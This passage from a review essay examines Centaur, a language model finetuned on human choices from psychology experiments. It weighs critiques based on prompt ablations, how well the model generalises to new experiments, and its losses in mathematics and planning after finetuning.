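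Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised cognitive models. It did worse than those models in other tasks, where Xie and Zhu kept the task but removed the past choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. This fits Binz and colleagues' earlier finding that Centaur's predictions were worse on two datasets when it had to predict each choice without the others.

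A model can still legitimately use past choices, because they reveal something about what the person has learned. For example, someone who has found a good option among the 30 may try its neighbours next. The concern is that a model could score well this way without using the payouts.

Liu and Ding suspected that Centaur could have inferred the task from what Xie and Zhu left in the prompt, so they removed the instructions completely or replaced them. They used the same two experiments and added a gardening task, in which people learn which trees to plant in which garden, and a reinforcement learning task.

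| What the prompt contained | Centaur against specialised models | Centaur against Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the trials, no instructions | Better on all four tasks | Better on two |
| Record of the trials, with an instruction always to answer J | Better on all four | Better on two |
| Only the person's choices | Better on two | Not reported |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it did significantly worse with every altered prompt than with the full one, which they take as a sign that it is still sensitive to context. They add that the full prompts may also help because they resemble its training data. They don't consider the general approach invalid.

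The test without instructions shows less than it seems to, because the record of the trials often reveals the task. A typical line from the gardening task describes a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden. The person rejects it, gets nothing, and learns that planting it would have earned 50 points. Anyone could work out the aim from a few such lines. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the task to fall to about chance without instructions, but a person given the same record would probably do better than that.

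The instruction to answer J is a more direct test, and Centaur clearly didn't follow it. Suppose a model that did follow it gave J a probability of 0.99 in the gardening task, where J means rejecting a tree. If the person rejected half the trees, the model's average NLL would be about 2.3, far worse than the 0.69 from random guessing.

But Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict participants, not to obey instructions, and these participants never received the altered instruction. Once a transcript shows someone pressing both keys, a good predictor should give the instruction little weight. In the task with several cues, people answer with numbers, so J isn't a possible answer. The first trial of each session would be a fairer test, because the model hasn't yet seen any of the participant's choices.

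### A low bar

Both critiques treat it as a warning sign if Centaur beats the specialised models with part of the prompt missing. This comparison depends on how good the specialised models are. Oh and Gobet also ran Centaur itself on altered prompts, and the table gives its NLL on Liu and Ding's four tasks. The scores for the specialised models are the ones Binz and colleagues published.

| Task | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, past choices only | Specialised model | Random guessing |
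|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Gardening | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

In the gardening task, Centaur does no better than random guessing when given only the past choices, so they don't help it. It still easily beats the specialised model, which does worse than guessing. In the other three tasks, the past choices do help, but Centaur still loses between about half and three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

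Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which Centaur did best. According to the published scores, these are also the four where its lead over the specialised models was largest, so it could lose a lot of accuracy and still be ahead.

### Smaller models trained on the same data

Oh and Gobet's main results come from fourteen smaller base models that they finetuned on Psych-101. These models have between 135 million and 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM and OLMo families. Oh and Gobet used the same prompts and the same split between training and test participants as for Centaur. In separate comparisons, they varied the size of the trainable adapters and the amount of training data.

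For new participants in familiar experiments, model size made little difference. In the eight Qwen and Llama models that Oh and Gobet mainly analysed, finetuning lowered the average NLL by 0.19. Going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters in the Qwen family lowered it by only another 0.02. With large enough adapters, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which is more than 100 times its size. More data of the same kind would probably add little, since using all of Psych-101 instead of half improved the largest model's NLL by only 0.008.

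This may be because the models have come close to the limit of how predictable people are in these experiments, or because Psych-101 rewards simple patterns that even a very small model can learn. The scores fit both explanations, so Oh and Gobet also altered the prompts.

### Four parts of a prompt

Oh and Gobet divide the information in a transcript into four parts and write the model's task as estimating this probability:

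$$P(\text{next choice} \mid \text{instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices})$$

The stimuli are what the person has seen, including on the current trial, and the feedback is what they learned after each earlier choice. Oh and Gobet compared the original prompt with three shorter ones:

| Prompt | A line from the gardening task |
|---|---|
| No instructions | A tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden, the key pressed, and the exact points |
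| Content masked | "You see a tree", the key pressed, and "some points" |
| Past choices only | The key pressed |

The last two prompts begin with a sentence that lists the possible keys. The masked prompt, which is new to this study, tests for a subtler shortcut, in which a model needs the familiar layout of a transcript to make its predictions but ignores the details. If a model does this, placeholders such as "some points" should work as well as real numbers.

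To compare experiments with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet calculate information retention:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the NLL of random guessing. A retention of 1 means that the model lost nothing, 0 means that it did no better than guessing, and a negative value means that it did worse.

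In the task with 30 options, guessing gives an NLL of 3.40 and Centaur scores 1.82 with the full prompt, an advantage of 1.58. Without instructions, it scores 1.95, so its advantage is 1.45 and its retention is 1.45 / 1.58 = 0.92. Retention falls to 0.60 with the content masked (NLL 2.45) and to 0.49 with past choices only (NLL 2.62).

Oh and Gobet averaged the retention of the eight smaller models over 27 experiments. They don't report averages for Centaur, so the approximate figures in the last two columns are calculated from the scores they list for it in each experiment.

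| Prompt | Smaller models, mean | Centaur, mean | Centaur, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Content masked | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.48 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.24 |

Based on the means, Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7 per cent of the total loss to the content of the stimuli and feedback, 12.5 per cent to the instructions and the rest to the layout. They conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the transcript can explain how well the models predict people.

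### Why the averages fall below zero

The means make the effect of masking look larger than it is in most experiments. Centaur's medians are positive for all three altered prompts, and its means are negative only because a few experiments have very low scores. The smaller models show the same pattern. Given only past choices, they did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 26 experiments that Oh and Gobet plot.

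Some of the very low scores seem to come from the way the masking works. In one version of the two-step task, each trial offers either spaceships V and X or spaceships M and D. The masked prompt leaves out which pair is on offer, so the model has to choose among four letters instead of two. Guessing among four letters gives an NLL of 1.39, but the formula still uses 0.69, the value for two. With past choices only, Centaur scored 1.23, which is better than guessing among four letters, but its retention comes out at about −2.5.

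The lowest retention, about −7, is in Psych-101's instrumental learning experiment, which has four casinos with two machines each. With the content masked, Centaur's NLL was 2.07, close to the 2.08 that guessing among eight letters would give. Oh and Gobet attribute the extreme retention value to dividing by a small advantage, only about 0.19. That magnifies the result, but the NLL was probably so high because the options were hidden.

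The medians are therefore a better guide to what Centaur uses. In a typical experiment, it loses about half of its advantage over guessing when the content is masked and about three-quarters when it is given only past choices. These losses are enough to reject the claim that it relies on past choices alone, but they also show that past choices and layout contribute more than the negative averages suggest.

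Removing the instructions usually lowers retention only slightly, probably because the rest of the transcript repeats most of what matters. In a task about finding a route through a subway network, however, the instructions specify which key leads in which direction, and Centaur's retention without them was only 0.33. Oddly, it was higher, at 0.69, with past choices only, possibly because that prompt includes a sentence listing the keys, which the prompt without instructions lacks. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may also misinterpret detailed descriptions when the prompt doesn't explain the task.

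Centaur's CogBench results are further evidence that it uses more than past choices. When Centaur plays a slot machine game itself, it can't tell from its own past choices alone which machine pays more. It won clearly more than Llama in the horizon task and the restless bandit, so it must have used the payouts too.

### Shuffling the earlier trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether the smaller models treat the order of trials correctly. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects. The sets of objects are independent and people get no feedback, so the order of earlier trials shouldn't affect the model's prediction. In the other experiment, people choose between money now and money later. Each offer depends on the previous answer, so shuffling the trials produces a sequence the experiment could never have generated.

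For each prediction, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the model's probabilities varied. As they had expected, the finetuned models' predictions hardly changed in the odd-one-out task but did change in the money task.

Shuffling the trials gives weaker evidence than the masking. In the odd-one-out task, a model that ignored the earlier trials would also be unaffected by their order. In the money task, a model that had merely learned the usual patterns of key presses would also be affected by shuffling. The test also covers only one experiment of each kind, because Oh and Gobet found only one suitable experiment with independent trials.

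Changing the content would be more informative than deleting it. Researchers could swap the payouts of two slot machines in a transcript, keep the person's choices the same, and check whether the model now favours the other machine. Asking people to continue from the same altered history would then show how much human choices shift. The masked prompts have no such human comparison, because nobody knows how well a person could predict choices from them.

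### From a good fit to a mechanism

Even if Centaur uses the same information as people, it may process it differently. This matters because Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it leads instead towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

Orr and colleagues compare Centaur with cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, computer models that simulate thinking through explicit steps for memory, learning and decisions. These models explain behaviour by proposing a mechanism, which rules out some results. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that finetuning could teach Centaur to reproduce either pattern if it appeared in the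 data.

Their title refers to a related problem. If Centaur's predictions failed, it would be unclear whether the fault lay in the training data, the finetuning method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion parameters. When a cognitive architecture's prediction fails, it is easier to identify which assumption about the mind needs to change.

This is a good argument against treating Centaur as a theory, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that finetuning made its behaviour more human-like. The flexibility is also mainly in the training method, since Centaur, once trained, makes definite predictions that can be wrong.

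Orr and colleagues also point out that people never did the text versions of the experiments in Psych-101. In the original go/no-go task, people saw colours and had to react quickly, while Centaur reads sentences about pressing a key. People might use different mental processes for the two versions. Wu and colleagues did give people text versions of 15 CogGym experiments, and the average answers were close to the original data. But people can reach similar average answers through different processes, and Psych-101 contains many other tasks.

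### Similar scores from models without the training

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tests whether models without Centaur's training can predict people equally well. If they can, a good fit can't be evidence that the training produced a human-like mechanism. The study used the two-step task and five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None had special training on the task, but a retrieval system looked up information about its rewards and added it to the prompt.

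The five models had NLLs of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur, 0.61 for the specialised model and 0.63 for Llama. This comparison has two serious problems. The first is how the study estimated the probabilities. The companies that host the models don't always provide probabilities, so the researchers asked for each decision 150 times at temperature zero and counted the answers. A model's answers should hardly vary at that setting, so the counts may reflect variation in the hosting service more than the model's own probabilities.

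The second problem is that the retrieved information included details about the current trial's reward, which participants learn only after they choose and which Centaur's prompt doesn't contain at that point either. When the researchers removed these details, the NLL rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, about the same as guessing. The close match therefore seems to depend on them.

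Whatever this experiment shows, human-level behaviour isn't enough to infer that a system works as people do. The study uses the term "ascription fallacy" for this inference. Very different systems can produce the same choices, and Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to reproduce human responses, so we would expect a good match whatever its mechanism.

The study also questions whether response times provide independent support. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it, but that uncertainty is calculated from its choice probabilities. A model that predicted people's choices perfectly would therefore show the same link, even if nothing inside it resembled human deliberation.

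The researchers checked Centaur's mechanism against four requirements from theories of how people do the two-step task. They found that it meets only one, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. It fails the other three because it doesn't update its parameters after each reward, has no explicit way to combine the chances of reaching each planet with the value of what is there, and lacks the limits of human memory.

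This assessment is based mainly on Centaur's design. A network with fixed parameters can still track the value of each option in its internal activations as it processes a transcript, and it might combine probabilities and values without a separate component. Researchers could test whether Centaur does this by looking for these values in its activations, changing them, and checking whether its predictions change as the theory implies.

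### Using the model to find gaps in theories

Oh and Gobet agree that their models and Centaur are not theories of cognition, since they don't explain how people make a choice. The strongest argument for using them is that they can estimate how predictable behaviour is. A psychologist whose theory predicts choices only slightly better than guessing can't tell from the score alone whether the theory is poor or people are erratic. If a finetuned model does much better on the same data, the theory is missing something.

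In the two-step task, guessing has an NLL of 0.69, the specialised model 0.60 and Centaur 0.50. The specialised model therefore improves on guessing by 0.09, about half of the 0.19 that Centaur shows is possible. Psychologists can also compare the models on individual choices, by finding trials that Centaur predicts well and the specialised model predicts badly, and then working out what those trials have in common.

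Earlier studies with other neural networks suggest that this can work. Oh and Gobet cite one that trained a network on 82.8 million moves in the board game 4-in-a-row and used it to find systematic failures in a model of how people plan. Another used about 13,000 choices between gambles and found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

Oh and Gobet call such an estimate a noise ceiling, but it is a minimum, because a better model might predict more. If Centaur predicts better than a theory mainly because it uses a person's tendency to repeat the same key, the gap is weak evidence about how people plan or learn. The altered prompts can help check for this by showing how much of the gap remains when the model has only past choices. Adding a simple term for repetition to the theory would be another check.

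Prediction can also be useful without a theory. Orr and colleagues recommend that Centaur's developers focus on improving its predictions for practical uses, such as planning for disasters or tailoring medical advice. They would limit Centaur to uses where errors aren't dangerous or where conditions are stable.

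## Whether the gain transfers and what happens to other abilities

A simulated patient for training psychiatrists has to hold a conversation and behave as people do in situations that Psych-101 doesn't cover. Centaur's shift towards the human profile on CogBench doesn't guarantee that the model can do either, because its training data covered most of CogBench's tasks and none of those tasks tests conversation. Namazova and colleagues argue that researchers can use a simulator to design studies in unexplored areas only if it generalises beyond known experiments.

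### Predicting people in new experiments

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that Psych-101 doesn't contain. Finetuning improved its predictions by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10, 95 per cent interval about 0.08 to 0.48), so the improvement is probably real but could be small. If the NLLs are normally distributed, a d of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen NLL from Centaur would be lower than one from the original Llama about 58 per cent of the time. Instruction-tuning, by contrast, made other models' predictions worse by an average d of 0.11.

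Oh and Gobet ran a similar test with the fourteen smaller models they had finetuned on Psych-101. They used 18 new experiments from Psych-201, including learning games, a Stroop task and grammar judgements. In familiar experiments, the eight Qwen and Llama models performed almost equally well, with average NLLs between 0.509 and 0.537. In the new ones, their averages ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide.

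The best model without finetuning was Qwen3-14B. All fourteen finetuned models beat it in familiar experiments, but only the three finetuned Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters beat it in new ones.

This doesn't mean finetuning failed to help the other eleven, since most are much smaller than Qwen3-14B. After finetuning, each of the eight Qwen and Llama models predicted people in the new experiments better on average. The table shows how much of the available information three of them captured, calculated as (ln k − NLL) / ln k, where k is the number of options. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

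| Model | Familiar experiments, before → after | New experiments, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 → 0.48 | 0.34 → 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.37 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.40 |

The gain in new experiments is a little over half the gain in familiar ones. These figures leave out three experiments in which people gave open-ended numbers, such as an estimate of the chance of an electric shock. Without those experiments, five finetuned models beat the original Qwen3-14B and a sixth tied with it, so the count of three models that beat it depends partly on the measure.

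Model size matters much more in new experiments than in familiar ones. Before finetuning, a Qwen model had an NLL 0.062 lower than one a tenth its size in familiar experiments and 0.118 lower in new ones. After finetuning, that advantage shrank to 0.014 in familiar experiments but was still 0.104 in new ones. Finetuning apparently lets a small model predict the experiments in Psych-101 almost as well as a large one, while its predictions elsewhere still depend largely on the base model.

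Finetuning made some models worse on the Stroop task. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's NLL from 0.28 to 0.63 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's from 0.29 to 0.45. The larger models in both families improved slightly.

Some of the new experiments use kinds of task that Psych-101 already covers. Two are versions of the two-step task, and five test learning from rewards or shocks. A stricter test would remove a whole type of task from the training data. Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every training subset, so they measured the benefit of adding participants but not of adding new kinds of experiment.

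Finetuning on human data of another kind doesn't necessarily help. Oh and Gobet tested Socrates, a pair of models that another group had finetuned on 2.9 million responses from social science experiments. The smaller model had an average NLL of 15.07 on Psych-101, which corresponds to giving each actual response a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Such a poor score suggests that the model gave most of its probability to answers in a different format. Oh and Gobet attribute the result to Socrates being trained to predict how people with a given profile answer a question, not how one person's choices develop over a session.

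### Remembering 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur under more extreme conditions. O'Grady (2025) reported the results in a *Science* news article, quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People can usually recall about seven digits, but Centaur recalled up to 256. In a reaction-time test, it gave responses of 1 millisecond, while people need roughly 200 milliseconds to see a signal and press a key.

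Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes people's attempts at recalling digits, and Centaur predicts these much better than a specialised model does, with an NLL of 0.55 against 0.94. But it evidently didn't learn from people's answers to ordinary lists that they fail at much longer ones.

Centaur can do this because the whole list is in its prompt. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that its context window isn't limited to three or four items, as people's working memory is, and that earlier items don't fade or interfere with one another.

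How researchers pick the model's answers also affects the result. Suppose Centaur gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 every time. If researchers always take the most likely digit, Centaur will repeat a list of any length perfectly. If they draw each digit at random according to its probability, it will get a seven-digit list right 48 per cent of the time and a 20-digit list 12 per cent of the time. A fair test of its memory should therefore use random draws.

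Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, conclude that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. This counts against the claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment researchers can describe in words, though it may not matter to someone who wants to predict choices in an ordinary gambling task.

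### Human examples that help on one task only

Researchers can also show a model human data in its prompt instead of finetuning it. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 digits perfectly. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory did little to make their results more human-like in most tasks.

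The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the full results of five participants as examples. They tested it on digit recall and on word recognition, in which participants say whether they have already seen each word. Examples from the same task made its scores more human-like. Examples from the other task made little or no difference, although both tasks test working memory. The model seems to have learned how people perform on a particular task, but not that people forget things in general.

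Wang and colleagues made the models answer from four short notes, which brought their digit recall scores much closer to people's but did not make their errors match better. When people got a digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time. The figure was 94 per cent for models working from notes, because they often cut the list short, and 56 per cent for models given only a reminder about human memory, because they tended to change one or two digits in the middle.

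A few examples in a prompt are a much weaker intervention than finetuning on ten million choices, and Centaur's gain in new experiments suggests that the effects of finetuning transfer better. The memory study is still a reason to test models on each task separately, even when two tasks supposedly measure the same ability.

### What Binz and colleagues checked

Training a model to be a useful assistant can weaken abilities it had before, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Binz and colleagues suggest that assistants' poorer predictions of human behaviour are a form of this tax. Finetuning on human choices could also weaken other abilities, such as mathematics.

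To check Centaur's other abilities, Binz and colleagues ran it on metabench, which condenses six standard benchmarks into a much shorter test. Centaur performed about as well as Llama overall and better on TruthfulQA.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems that take several steps |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most sensible continuation of a text |
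| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding false answers that many people believe |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to |

The improvement on TruthfulQA is a little surprising, since a model that learns from people might repeat more of their misconceptions, though Psych-101 mostly records choices in experiments, not popular beliefs about health or history. The improvement also may not be general. Of Oh and Gobet's eight Qwen and Llama models, five scored higher on TruthfulQA after finetuning and three lower, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

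Metabench doesn't test whether a model follows detailed instructions, holds a conversation, completes a long task or refuses dangerous requests. Binz and colleagues finetuned Centaur from a base model, which had less ability in these areas to lose than an assistant would. Anyone who finetunes an assistant on human choices would need to test these abilities separately.

### Losses in mathematics and planning

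Oh and Gobet tested a wider range of abilities in an appendix. They compared each of the eight finetuned Qwen and Llama models with its base model on the six metabench tests, five tests of ethical judgement, seven of language and everyday reasoning, and 14 of planning. The planning tests include questions about which actions are possible in a given situation and whether a plan would work. The table shows the change after finetuning, in percentage points. The language average leaves out one test that uses a different scale.

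| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Metabench average | Planning average | Language average | Ethics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | −25 | −7 | −4 | −2 | +13 |
| Qwen 1.7B | −15 | −5 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B | −5 | −3 | −5 | +1 | +2 |
| Qwen 8B | −17 | −1 | −6 | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen 14B | −12 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Llama 1B | −5 | −3 | −15 | −1 | −1 |
| Llama 3B | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
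| Llama 8B | −10 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

Mathematics got significantly worse in six of the eight models, and so did planning. Language and everyday reasoning, which are closer to the training data, hardly changed on average. The results for ethics are hard to interpret because the smallest Qwen model's 13-point gain comes almost entirely from a 56-point jump on one test, and the largest Llama model's score on that same test fell by 16 points.

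About 13 of the 256 comparisons would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone, but the losses in mathematics and planning are too consistent for chance to explain.

Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models have room for both old and new abilities, while smaller ones lose old abilities as they gain new ones. The mathematics scores support this only weakly. The smallest Qwen model lost the most, but the 4B model lost less than the two larger ones. In the Llama family the largest model lost the most, though the smallest may have had little mathematical ability to lose. Scores may also have fallen because finetuning on Psych-101, where most responses are a single key or number, made the models more likely to answer GSM8K problems immediately instead of working through the several steps they require. Researchers could check this by comparing the length of the models' answers before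 and after finetuning.

The metabench average obscures much of the decline. The 14B model lost 12 points in mathematics but only 2 on average, because its other five scores barely changed. Centaur seems to have avoided this kind of loss, perhaps because it is five times the size of the largest model in the table or because its adapters are half as wide.

A condensed benchmark can also miss fairly large changes. The smallest Qwen model scored 9 points lower on MMLU after finetuning, but the drop was not statistically significant. Centaur could therefore have lost several points on some of the six tests, even though its results appeared stable.

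### Why finetuning can suppress an ability

Finetuning makes the responses in the new data more likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses become less likely. Finetuning can also change responses to prompts that have little to do with the new data, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a model that learned to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Given only the input "Hello, world!", it responded with an amount of carbohydrate. Across 19 finetuned models, scores for general abilities were an average of 33.2 points lower than those of the original models.

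| Finetuned for | Ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics | Following instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Programming | Programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| Programming | Questions within a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Programming | Planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that an input isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |
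| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |

None of these models learned from human choices, so the figures don't predict what would happen to a model like Centaur. But they show that the largest losses can be in abilities that metabench doesn't test, such as conversation and following instructions.

An ability that disappears from a model's answers may still exist inside the model. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), using an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. Each symbol had several interchangeable forms, as English has "sofa" and "couch". They trained small networks on the full language, then finetuned them on text that used only some of the forms, in one experiment half of them.

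The networks soon stopped producing the missing forms, whose share in that experiment fell from 50 per cent to nearly zero. To test whether the networks could still process these forms, Luo and colleagues compared the internal activations for pairs of texts that were identical except that one used a missing form. The activations stayed almost identical long after the missing forms had disappeared from the output, and the networks could still predict what came next when a prompt contained one. In the analogy, they no longer produced "couch" but still processed it as a synonym for "sofa". The internal representations began to change only after orders of magnitude more training.

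A simplified version of their model shows why the output changes so quickly. If the internal representations stay fixed, the first step of finetuning pushes the probability of each possible next word y, given the preceding text x, in proportion to this difference:

$$p_{\text{finetuning}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)$$

Training therefore strongly pushes down the probability of a word that was common in the original data but never appears in the new data. The network can make this change by adjusting how it turns its representations into output, without changing the representations themselves.

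The slower change, the loss of the internal representation, comes from random drift in the parameters. The time it takes is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, while the time until the output changes is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time before a behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before its internal representation starts to disappear. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between the loss of behaviour and the loss of representation in a network that they trained on two human languages and then finetuned on one.

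Any losses in Centaur are easier to reverse, because Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged. Switching off the adapters restores all the original model's abilities but also removes what Centaur learned about human choices.

Tang and colleagues offer a way to combine the two. The finetuned model generates an answer, which the original model receives as input before generating its own. This kept 92 per cent of the gains from finetuning and recovered 94 per cent of the lost general abilities. An assistant playing a patient could similarly run the conversation and use Centaur to predict what a person would choose, but this use is speculative because Tang and colleagues didn't test their method on models of human behaviour.

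### When a better score makes a model less human

Finetuning on human choices is meant to produce some losses of ability. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on economic games, it predicted human players with 64 per cent accuracy but artificial players with only 35 per cent. People also did badly at predicting artificial players, so the lower figure is a good result for human-likeness despite showing poor ability. Extra training that raised it would make Centaur less human-like, even though its predictions would improve.

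The digit test shows the same conflict in reverse, because recalling 256 digits would count as a success on an ability benchmark but makes Centaur a poor model of how people remember digits.

Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which abilities a model should keep. A simulated pupil should get some arithmetic wrong, so a lower mathematics score may be acceptable, but only if the model makes the same mistakes as pupils. It should still follow the teacher's instructions and stay on the subject. The 12 points that Qwen 14B lost in mathematics don't show whether its new errors resemble people's.

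### A before-and-after test

Researchers could examine the trade-off by finetuning two copies each of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, one copy on human choices and the other on the artificial-agent transcripts already suggested as a control for CogBench. If both copies lose the same amount of mathematical ability, the cause is probably the transcript format or finetuning in general. If only the human-trained copy loses mathematical ability, the cause is more likely to be the human choices.

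The training data should leave out whole types of task, such as every two-step task and every memory test. All the models, including the two originals, would then take the same tests with the same prompts:

| What to test | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Predict new participants, then play the games unaided | Better predictions but no more human-like play |
| Types of task left out of training | The same, plus error rates in each condition | Little or no gain over the original model |
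| Human limits | Recall lists of 3 to 50 digits, drawing answers at random | A typical span far above seven |
| Mathematics and planning | Full-length GSM8K and planning tests | A loss of more than 5 points |
| Assistant abilities | Detailed instructions, long conversations, tasks with many steps, dangerous requests | A loss of more than 5 points, or fewer refusals |
| Switching between aims | Ask for the answer most people would give, then for the correct answer | The same answer to both when they should differ |

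The ability tests need enough questions to detect a loss of 5 points. For a model that gets about 80 per cent right, 100 questions give a standard error of 5.7 points for the difference between two runs, so even a 10-point drop could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would usually make the test more precise.

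If an ability declines, researchers can check whether finetuning suppressed or erased it. They could put a few worked examples in the prompt, or look for the relevant information in the model's activations. If the examples restore the ability, finetuning had only suppressed it.

Low-rank adapters also make it possible to measure more directly how much ability a model loses as it becomes more human-like. Researchers could reduce α, the strength of the adapters, from its full value to zero in ten steps. At each step, they would measure how well the model predicts people's behaviour in the tasks left out of training and how well it does on the ability tests, then plot one against the other. If most of the loss in ability came near full strength, slightly weaker adapters could keep most of the human-likeness and avoid much of the loss.
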